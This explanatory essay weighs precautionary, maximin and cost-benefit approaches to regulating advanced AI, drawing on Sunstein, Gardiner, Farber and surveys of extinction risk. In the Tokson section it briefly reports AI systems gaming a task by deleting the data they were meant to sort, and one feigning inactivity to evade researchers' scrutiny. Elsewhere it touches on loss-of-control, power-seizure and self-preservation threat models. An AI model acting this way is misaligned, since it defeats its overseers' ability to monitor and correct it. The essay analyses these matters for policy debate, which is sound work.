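# Arguments for and against a precautionary or risk-management approach to advanced AI

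## What precaution and risk management mean

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a serious possible harm can justify protective action before science has established that the harm will occur. In risk management, people identify hazards, estimate the risks, compare them with the level they are willing to tolerate, reduce any that exceed it and monitor the rest. Regulators have long applied both approaches to pollution and toxic chemicals. As of late 2026, people disagree about whether either approach justifies slowing, limiting or halting the development of advanced AI, which many expect to bring very large benefits and some expect to cause catastrophe.

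"Advanced AI" here means the most capable general-purpose systems, which write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the stronger ones that developers are now building. One feared catastrophe is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". People could also misuse the systems, for instance to make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. A government, a small group or an AI system itself might also use such capabilities to seize power. On the benefits, Amodei (2026) expects in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Amodei runs the AI developer Anthropic and has a commercial interest in that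 forecast, though the essay calls for slower progress.

Developers release new AI systems faster than researchers gather evidence about their dangers. A government that acts early may therefore entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Environmental regulators faced a version of it decades earlier.

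### From German clean-air law to Wingspread

The precautionary principle grew out of a complaint that officials had often let an activity continue because no one had proved it harmful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where proof that it caused lung disease came too late to prevent severe damage. In German the principle was called *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "principle of foresight". Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, finds it in German clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s and in English-language documents from 1982. One of those German laws was the Federal Immission Control Act of March 1974. Its stated purpose was to protect against harmful environmental effects and to prevent them from arising, according to *Federal Immissions Control Act Event*, a record kept by Germany's environment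 agency, Umweltbundesamt.

That second aim departs from older law. Under the rule of danger prevention, as Umweltbundesamt's *Precautionary principle* explains, the state must step in when damage is foreseeable with a reasonable degree of probability. Precaution lets the state step in earlier, on plausible or serious indications of a risk, and whoever is causing the concern must then refute those indications. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Groundwater Protection in Selected Countries* identifies two further steps in the principle's development: federal German guidelines of 1986, which called on authorities to act even on unproven risks, and a 1990 declaration by ministers from 34 countries at Bergen, Norway, which was the first international statement of the principle.

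Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. In January 1998, 32 scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a more demanding version of the principle. Their statement, published in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) by the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, holds that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and that the activity's proponent, not the public, bears the burden of proof.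 The participants complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove the damage afterwards.

### Harm, evidence and response

Both texts have the same structure. The economist Alan Randall, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, expresses it as a formula with three blanks: if evidence stronger than E points to a threat more serious than T, we should respond with a remedy more potent than R. Nearly all disputes about precaution are about how to fill in these blanks.

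Versions of the precautionary principle differ in how serious a threatened harm must be before they apply. The Rio Declaration requires a threat of serious or irreversible damage, while the Wingspread Statement applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment. A rule for AI would be very different depending on whether it applied at the prospect of human extinction, a million deaths or a wave of fraud.

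Evidence of a threat can be weak without being absent. The philosopher David Resnik asks that a threat be plausible, meaning that scientific arguments support it, but notes that a plausible threat may still be very improbable. Regulators can also interpret evidence cautiously. Researchers in pure science try above all to avoid reporting an effect that does not exist, while regulators may worry more about missing a real one. For example, toxicologists often divide the dose that animals tolerate by 100 to set an acceptable dose for people. They choose this margin to err on the side of safety, not because they have found that people are 100 times as sensitive.

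In German practice, precautionary responses range from gathering information to banning a substance outright. For AI, the range includes incident reporting, tests before release, a temporary pause and a permanent ban. A person can therefore accept the precautionary principle for AI and still oppose a pause, provided a milder response is adequate to the threat. Randall would also accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence, which is a reason to start with testing and monitoring.

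### Weak and strong versions

Principle 15 is the standard example of weak precaution. Under it, a government may not refuse a cost-effective measure merely because the science is unsettled, but it may refuse for other reasons, and the principle does not specify which measure to adopt. Strong precaution is more prescriptive. As Munthe (2020) formulates it in *Precautionary Principle*, society has reason to ensure that a potentially very harmful activity does not go ahead unless someone has shown that its risks are not too serious. Wingspread's burden of proof has a similar effect.

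The standard of proof matters at least as much as who bears the burden of proof. Defenders of a strong precautionary principle usually want the developer to demonstrate safety to a stated standard, where previously the public had to demonstrate danger to a stated standard. Critics object that nobody can prove a new technology safe, so a strong principle would halt all progress. This objection applies to a demand for absolute certainty, which defenders usually don't make. Shifting the burden also changes incentives. A company that needs evidence of safety in order to sell its product has a reason to look for it, whereas a company whose product is presumed safe until proven otherwise may be better off not knowing.

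The objection does succeed against absolute versions of precaution. The German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a ban on risking the extermination of humanity, however small the risk. Munthe replies that every option carries some slight risk of extermination, so the ban rules out everything and cannot help anyone choose. Precaution also forgoes benefits and creates new risks, and a usable version has to specify how much loss and added risk is reasonable. For AI, this means that banning the technology must pass the same test as releasing it. If forgoing the technology could cause the kind of harm that the rule forbids, the rule prohibits both options and has to be rewritten.

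In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of extinction. They concede that the principle's exact legal meaning is still disputed. Even if they are right about the law, their weak premise, that a lack of certainty cannot excuse inaction, does little to settle what the regulation should contain. Either a duty to test models before release or a duty to stop training them could satisfy it.

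### Risk management and cost-benefit analysis

Randall describes ordinary risk management as having two stages. Scientists estimate what could happen and how likely it is, and officials then choose a response in light of people's values and interests. AI developers have adopted parts of this approach. Bengio and colleagues list threat modelling (working out how a system could lead to harm), testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents, and they count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

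At the second stage, officials can apply a fixed limit on risk and require any activity above it to stop or become safer. More often they use cost-benefit analysis, which allows any risk if the gain is large enough. They assign a monetary value to every consequence, then compute an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A bet with a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of losing $5 has an expected value of $10 minus $4.50, or $5.50.

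To include deaths, analysts use the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. US policy uses a figure of about that size. It measures what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, and it may not carry over unchanged to a risk that threatens everyone at once.

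Consequences also fall at different times, and analysts often discount future benefits and harms, counting them for less than present ones. At a yearly discount rate of r, an amount X that arrives in t years is worth X/(1 + r)<sup>t</sup> today. Over long periods, the choice of rate can determine the result of the calculation. A benefit of $1 million in 50 years is worth about $228,000 now at 3% and about $34,000 at 7%. Two reasons for discounting are that money can earn a return in the meantime and that people may be richer later and need the extra less. These reasons apply less obviously to lives.

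### One release, three verdicts

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can either release it today or spend six months on safeguards first. The numbers in this example are invented. Release would bring $800 billion in benefits, which for simplicity all arrive on the release date. It would also bring a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone will use the model to start an epidemic that kills a million people. The six months of work would cut that chance to 1 in 10,000.

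A cost-benefit analyst counts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths as 1,000 expected deaths, a loss of $10 billion at $10 million each. Subtracting this from the $800 billion benefit makes releasing today worth $790 billion. With the safeguards, the expected loss falls to $1 billion, but the remaining $799 billion comes half a year later and is worth only about $780 billion today at a 5% discount rate. The analyst therefore recommends immediate release. At a 2% rate, the later release would be worth about $791 billion, and the analyst would recommend waiting. The analyst would also recommend waiting at a 5% rate if the chance of an epidemic from releasing today were above roughly 1 in 470 and the safeguards still removed nine-tenths of it.

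A risk manager might allow each release at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths, without considering the $800 billion. Today's model carries ten times that risk, so the developer must wait. After six months the model meets the limit, and the developer may release it and monitor its use.

Under strong precaution, the developer would have to show that the release meets the regulator's safety standard. The 1 in 10,000 figure is an estimate for something that has never happened, and if the regulator finds the support for it too thin, the developer could not release the model even after six months. Weak precaution only rules out the argument that the developer can skip safeguards because nobody has proved the danger. It leaves open whether a six-month delay is "cost-effective", and answering that requires the analyst's calculations.

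The analyst and the risk manager accepted the same probabilities but disagreed about whether benefits can offset risk. The precautionary regulator doubted the probabilities.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists use "risk" in a narrow sense, for situations in which people know the possible outcomes and can assign a probability to each, as with dice. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Under ignorance, they cannot even list all the possible outcomes.

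Treating the release as a case of risk depended on an invented probability of 1 in 1,000. Without that number, we can't calculate an expected value, so we can't do cost-benefit analysis in its usual form. Some defenders of precaution then turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin doesn't require probabilities, but it does require a list of possible outcomes, so it also fails under ignorance, when we don't know what all the outcomes could be.

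Real problems seldom fit into one category. A forecaster who can say only that a chance lies between 1% and 10% lacks a precise probability but still knows something. The available evidence also differs between AI hazards. Fraud and cyberattacks leave records that investigators can study, but Bengio and colleagues report that the evidence for dangers that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise concludes that the conditions that could set off catastrophic and existential risks remain insufficiently understood. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a clean test result may be weak evidence of how they will behave after release. Any figure for the chance that AI causes human extinction is therefore a judgement, without the kind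 of records that support figures for road deaths.

### Positions in late 2026

At the prohibitionist end, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban AI in the US that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and impose prison terms of up to 20 years. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress and notes that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, including from heads of AI companies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, but would resume, as slowly as competition allowed, if China seemed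 determined to race regardless. In November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also called for a pause; according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Amodei wants developers to slow down but considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI as well as on whether they do. The World Internet Conference emphasizes safeguards, saying that where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. At the accelerationist end, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong essay, argues that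 a pause would drive away the investment behind AI progress, that restarting would be difficult, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate existential risk.

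## Avoiding the worst case when probabilities are unknown

### Risks on every side

A regulator who applies strong precaution to one danger often creates or prolongs another. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) criticized the strong precautionary principle, which demands regulation whenever a risk to health, safety or the environment is minimally plausible, no matter how speculative the evidence or how high the cost. He concluded that this principle, taken literally, forbids every option, including doing nothing. He thought no reasonable person could reject the weak version.

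Regulation can cause harm by withholding a benefit, as when long testing protects patients from bad drugs but delays good ones. It can also replace one hazard with another, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. And it costs money, which matters because poorer people tend to be less healthy. When Sunstein wrote, estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ranged from $7 million to $50 million. At the low end, a rule costing $200 million a year, such as a proposed tightening of the US limit on arsenic in drinking water, might cause as many as 30 deaths a year, and that rule might save as few as six lives. Sunstein does not vouch for these figures. But because they could be right, a principle that forbids any action with a small chance of serious harm forbids tightening the arsenic limit as well as allowing the arsenic.

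Many people nevertheless find that the principle gives clear advice. Sunstein thinks this is because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, they worry more about new hazards than familiar ones, and when an outcome frightens them, they can forget how improbable it is. These habits could easily distort judgements about AI, because people could identify the victims of an AI disaster but not the patients whom a cancelled system would have cured. Sunstein concedes that precaution may correct for opposite errors, such as officials' short-sightedness and people's unrealistic optimism about their own safety.

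The usual response is to limit the principle to catastrophes. A regulator can then distinguish an option that risks ordinary losses from one that risks the end of civilisation. Sunstein (2005), himself a critic of the principle, proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*, under which regulators who face catastrophic risks without assignable probabilities might do best to follow maximin. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, note that more and more writers favour a principle limited to catastrophes, and Druzin and colleagues use Sunstein's version to justify regulating AI. This limit helps only if just one of the options risks catastrophe, and forgoing advanced AI might also lead to one, such as a pandemic that AI would have stopped.

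### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

Someone who always followed maximin would never cross a road. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify when the rule is sensible. He begins with a choice between option A, where you either receive $100 or get shot, and option B, where you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you compare only the worst outcomes, so you choose B. Most people would agree, but only because the probabilities are unknown and the possible gains are small. If you knew that A almost always paid the $100 and B almost always ended in the slap, A might be better. You might also hesitate to choose B if A paid enough to save your child's life.

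Gardiner takes his conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin to argue for principles of justice but thought it suited only unusual situations. In those situations, the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and finds the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, because otherwise anyone could win an argument by imagining a worse disaster. According to Hopster, scholars who disagree about almost everything else in precaution agree that threats must be realistic.

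On this argument, a chooser who lacks probabilities can compare only the outcomes. One option could end in something intolerable, while the other guarantees something tolerable. The chooser hardly wants the extra gains that the dangerous option offers, so taking it would be foolhardy. If any of the conditions fails, there may again be a reason to gamble, which is why Rawls said that they work best in combination.

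Gardiner believes that climate change meets his conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the large cost of stabilising emissions. He also thinks that the principle matches our reasons for buying insurance. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this approach, arguing that a collection of practices from navigation matches people's precautionary intuitions better than any single principle. Even if that is right, we can still ask whether Gardiner's conditions hold for AI.

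### The conditions applied to advanced AI

Human extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, but whether it is a realistic one is more disputed. In the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) argues that every part of the extinction scenario has precedents. AI systems surpassed people at chess and Go. One system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted the data instead, and another learned to appear inactive to escape its researchers' scrutiny. Humans, the most capable species, have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. These analogies are loose and don't make the threat likely, but they do make it more than a fantasy, which is all that Gardiner's realism condition requires.

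Tokson was responding to the argument in *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify restricting people's freedom. He replied that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise figures. He wrote that when a technology carries a meaningful but unquantified chance of catastrophe, governments can follow maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. He preferred regulating AI to waiting, and he called California's SB 1047 a small step in the right direction. The bill, then pending, would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models.

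Tokson's article also contains an argument that is in tension with this one. He wants policymakers to heed a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, and he thinks forecasters can estimate the probability of each stage of the scenario from its precedents and multiply the results. But anyone who trusts such estimates can compute rough expected values and has less need of maximin. Those who distrust them may turn to maximin, but can then cite the 10% only as a sign that experts take the threat seriously. Using both arguments requires treating the estimates as limits on a range of probabilities, which calls for a subtler rule than maximin.

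The condition that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Gardiner could describe the cost of climate policy as manageable, but nobody who accepts Amodei's forecast of cures for most major diseases could say that about a ban on advanced AI. A person dying of one of those diseases cares a great deal about gains beyond what the world offers today.

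Defenders of caution can reply that extinction would also prevent these gains, such as cures. That is true, but halting AI may prevent them too. The possible outcomes are that AI succeeds, that the world carries on without it, or that humanity dies out, and the gains exist only if AI succeeds. The reply explains why extinction is worse than carrying on without AI, which hardly anyone denies, but Gardiner's condition concerns how carrying on without AI compares with succeeding with it.

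The reply is better suited to defending a pause. If developers can resume later, a pause only postpones the gains, and its only downsides are the losses from the delay and any chance that development never restarts. But maximin itself gives little support to a pause. Extinction is possible again once development resumes, so "pause, then build" has the same worst outcome as "build now". Even if a pause makes that outcome much less likely, maximin ignores likelihoods. It clearly favours only a permanent ban, for which the condition on gains is least plausible.

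The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Aldred's way of rescuing the condition, which interprets "caring little" in terms of incommensurability. On this demanding reading, people may want the gains very much, but some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved that plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extended earlier results by the philosopher Martin Peterson and reached a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. The argument concerns two options that each have one catastrophic outcome, where neither catastrophe is preferable to the other and neither is negligibly unlikely. Under a modest precautionary rule, we must reject whichever option makes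 its catastrophe sufficiently more likely. Stewart shows that this rule is inconsistent with accepting the riskier option in even one such case. Anyone who adopts the rule must therefore hold that no benefit, not even the end of cancer, could justify that much extra risk. Some people will accept this for extinction, but it is harder to accept for a disaster that kills a million people, because a sufficiently good medicine might save more.

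### Sunstein on Knightian uncertainty

Sunstein returns to maximin in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which considers four objections to it. The first, which he finds weakest, is that the argument for maximin is trivial. People should obviously avoid a catastrophe if doing so means giving up almost nothing they want, just as they should pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe of unknown probability. Sunstein replies that real policy disputes rarely involve such small sacrifices. Eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more", so the question worth asking is whether to follow maximin when it requires large sacrifices.

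Economists objected to Rawls that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Suppose that one option almost certainly brings great wealth but has a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. The other brings a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second option, which seems mad. Sunstein answers that the example includes probabilities, which nobody has under pure Knightian uncertainty. A person who refuses to gamble at unknown odds can consistently accept a one-in-a-million risk. Sunstein allows that the objection can succeed when the uncertainty is bounded, as when regulators know the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%.

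The economist Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Their choices would then reveal the odds they have in mind. Sunstein points out that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this doesn't show that the dogs know the odds of meeting a car. Similarly, if someone hides the proportion of blue and green balls in an urn, your bet on a colour reveals something about you but doesn't reveal the proportion. Sunstein considers the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years similarly unknown, and asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%.

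Sunstein concedes most to the objection that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often find frequencies, and when they can't, they can usually set bounds, such as above 1% and below 5%. He insists only that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them. Whether AI is one depends on how tightly anyone can bound the risk. An official who can say only that it lies between 1% and 99% is close to knowing nothing, but narrower bounds may be enough to show that a policy is worthwhile at both ends of the range. The official would then be using a form of break-even analysis and wouldn't need maximin.

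One can also argue for precaution when the probabilities are known. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes pessimism about unknown odds from risk-avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse outcomes even when the odds are known. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If so, a defender of caution about AI could accept a precise estimate of the danger and still give the worst outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify.

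Sunstein's own approach depends on the sizes of the outcomes. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is one unit better. That is a poor reason if the extra unit hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10, but a good one if the unit is the difference between life and death. Officials should therefore ask how much worse the worst case is and how much they would give up to avoid it. They can often answer both without probabilities if they can judge roughly how far apart the outcomes are. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year and could at worst lose $10 million, maximin requires a ban, but Sunstein sees good reason to ignore the rule in that case.

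He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards, some of which have a 90% chance of occurring. Maximin requires the society to spend money on the catastrophes first, and eliminating even one of them might leave nothing for the hazards that will almost certainly occur.

Sunstein gives maximin a qualified endorsement. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains don't differ hugely, and following the rule doesn't require giving up a great deal. He warns that the best cases for new technologies "may promise miracles". Yet he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he names AI, together with pandemics and climate change. He accepts that this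 may mean taking too many precautions.

This conclusion applies only partly to AI. The worst case is bad enough, but a permanent ban fails Sunstein's tests on gains and costs if the optimistic forecasts are even roughly right. Safety testing, better security and a reliable means of shutting systems down also count as "strong protective measures", and they pass his tests far more easily because they give up much less of AI's benefit.

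### Weighting the best case against the worst

Other rules, such as minimax regret, also need no probabilities but do take account of the best case. An option's regret in a given state of the world is the difference between its result and the best result available in that state. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. In an invented example, building advanced AI gains $200 trillion if it is safe and loses $1,000 trillion if it is dangerous, while a ban changes nothing. The largest regret is $200 trillion for the ban, if AI is safe, and $1,000 trillion for building, if AI is dangerous, so the rule favors the ban. Building would win if the possible gain exceeded $1,000 trillion, whereas under maximin the ban would win however large the gain.

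Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes what he calls the α-precautionary principle, for cases in which fat tails (probability distributions whose extreme outcomes become unlikely only slowly) or other obstacles prevent officials from quantifying a risk. Officials give the worst case a weight of α, between 0 and 1, and give the rest to the best case. If H<sub>W</sub> is the harm in the worst case and H<sub>B</sub> the harm in the best, the cost of taking no precautions is

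αH<sub>W</sub> + (1 − α)H<sub>B</sub>

An α of 1 gives maximin. Each "case" can also be the expected outcome under a model, for example when one model predicts an expected harm of $1 billion, another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right.

Farber applies the formula to climate change. With a worst case of $1 trillion, a harmless best case and α at 0.5, society should be willing to pay $500 billion to avoid the risk. He then tries a very optimistic α of 0.01, assumes that warming might even bring a $1 trillion benefit, and values the end of civilisation at $1,000 trillion. The cost of doing nothing is 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about $9 trillion, so even the optimist should invest heavily in prevention. (Farber takes the value of civilisation from an estimate of about $10<sup>16</sup>, which is really $10,000 trillion. Correcting the slip strengthens his conclusion.)

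In the AI example, unlike the climate one, the answer depends heavily on α. At α = 0.5, building has a cost of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 200, or $400 trillion, so the rule favours the ban. At α = 0.01, the cost is 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 200, or −$188 trillion, which is a net gain, so the rule favours building. The answer changes at an α of one-sixth. In the climate case, optimism made little difference because the best outcome was worth so little compared with the worst. Farber recognised the importance of a large upside when he considered nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small particles and devices. He thought the rule would not justify blocking research, though it would justify safety studies and limits on public exposure. AI may combine benefits as large as those hoped for from nanotechnology with a worst case as bad as the one he feared from climate change, so the choice of α can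 determine whether the rule favours a ban.

That choice is a value judgement, and Farber wants officials to make it openly. They would ask which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how optimistic to be in balancing the two. A central agency could publish standard values of α so that departments didn't each set their own. But evidence can't determine α the way it can determine a probability, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about α. Also, when an option has only two possible outcomes, the formula gives the same answer as an expected value calculation in which α is the probability of the worse one. In that case, an official who won't estimate the chance of extinction but sets α at 0.01 will make the same decision as one who estimates the chance at 1%.

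### When preferences are incomplete

People who can't say whether building or banning AI would be better aren't necessarily confused. The evidence may allow many different probabilities, or they may see no right way to weigh a longer life for millions against a chance of extinction. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete, and Stewart cites slowing AI research as an example of the difficulty. Stewart argues against precautionary rules for most of the paper but ends with a limited defence of one. Its first step is to discard any option that doesn't have the highest expected value under at least one of the probabilities the evidence allows. The second is to apply a version of maximin to the remaining options, choosing the one whose lowest expected value across those probabilities is highest.

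The example below illustrates the steps by adding a third option to the invented figures. It assumes experts can agree only that the chance of AI being dangerous is between 1% and 20%. All amounts are in trillions of dollars.

| Option | Result if AI is safe | Result if AI is dangerous | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Build now | 200 | −1,000 | 188 | −40 |
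| Build slowly, with safeguards | 150 | −200 | 146.5 | 80 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain maximin selects the ban, because its worst result is zero. Stewart's rule eliminates the ban at the first step, because building slowly has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Building now is best at 1% and building slowly is best at 20%, so both survive. The lowest expected value is −40 for building now and 80 for building slowly, so the rule selects building slowly. The result depends on which probabilities people can exclude. If they couldn't rule out a 50% chance of danger, building slowly would have an expected value of −25 at that probability, so the ban would survive the first step and the rule would select it at the second.

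The order of the steps is also disputed. Stewart contrasts the rule with a proposal by the philosopher Paul Bartha and colleagues, who would avoid catastrophe first and maximise expected value afterwards. Committed advocates of precaution may prefer that order. Others object to any strict order because they think a vast advantage on one test should outweigh a small disadvantage on the other.

Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, propose a rule that ranks one option above another only if it does better in both the best case and the worst case, each computed over a set of probabilities. In the table, building slowly ranks above the ban because its best case is 146.5 and its worst is 80, while both are zero for the ban. Building now has a better best case than building slowly but a worse worst case, so the rule doesn't rank them. The economists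 show that one way to rank such pairs is to weight the two cases by a single value of α, much as Farber does. With these figures, anyone who gives the worst case a weight above about 0.26 should build slowly. The rule can thus eliminate some policies without a value for α, but choosing among the rest still requires deciding how cautious to be.

### Unlisted outcomes and gradual steps

These rules all start from a list of possible outcomes, and for a new technology the list is probably incomplete. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds a residual state for everything nobody has thought of. The analyst gives that state a weight and assumes limits on how differently two options could turn out in it. In one version of the rule, the safe option wins if its smallest assumed advantage in the residual state, multiplied by the weight, exceeds the other option's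 weighted advantage across the listed states. This formalizes a familiar argument for caution: if most surprises are unpleasant, a study of the known risks will underestimate the harm from the less familiar option. Applying the argument to AI requires some reason to think the surprises would be mostly bad, since AI might also lead to unforeseen cures.

Even with the right rule and a complete list, people have to decide whether to apply the rule to each decision separately or to many together. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, notes that each decision to develop or release a slightly more advanced system adds very little to the total chance of extinction. If a government judges these decisions one at a time, none is risky enough to trigger precaution, and because each brings benefits, the precautionary principle may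 even require the government to go ahead. If it judges them all together, the principle probably recommends caution. A hundred releases that each carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would together carry a chance of nearly 10%. The principle doesn't specify which way to judge them. Vredenburgh suspects that politicians will think short-term, as they have with climate change, and so doubts that precautionary reasoning will lead them to ban powerful AI.

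## Whether disputed probabilities can justify action

A trustworthy probability of catastrophe would settle much of the argument about how cautious to be with AI. But researchers' published estimates range from less than 1% to 70%, and critics say none of them should influence policy.

### What AI researchers estimate

A widely quoted figure of 5% comes from a survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023 and published two years later in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. One question asked respondents to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents also answered one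 of three randomly assigned questions about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Outcome in the question | Respondents | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
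| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the broader question. The inconsistency is smaller than these medians suggest, because most people seem to answer in round numbers. The median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say at least 10%, and that share was 47% for the broader question and 51% for loss of control.

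Wording affected answers to other questions far more. Respondents asked when machines would outperform people at every task gave an even chance by 2047, while those asked about every occupation gave an even chance by 2116, although the two questions ask for nearly the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute found a more extreme effect among college graduates. When the question included examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", their estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace replies that an AI researcher who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to round it to 5%.

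Worried researchers may also have been keener to take part. Grace thinks this had little effect, because the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence against such bias, but it makes the survey weaker evidence of expert opinion, because people who have barely considered a subject can only guess. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% of the AI experts it surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves and acquire resources.

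Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports other critics' complaint that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI might cause it, and that such speculation draws attention away from discrimination and lost privacy. Grace concedes that it is unclear from the answers how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction.

Despite the median of 5%, most respondents did not favor slowing down. When asked which rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 39% a faster one.

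### Forecasters and newer estimates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among nuclear and biological risk experts, and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk. The question excluded outcomes in which people are disempowered but survive, which would make these figures lower than the survey's even if both sets of respondents held the same views. But the superforecasters and the AI experts answered the same question and still differed by a factor of about eight. The superforecasters have the better record on short-term questions and the AI experts know the technology better, but neither group has a record of forecasting extinction.

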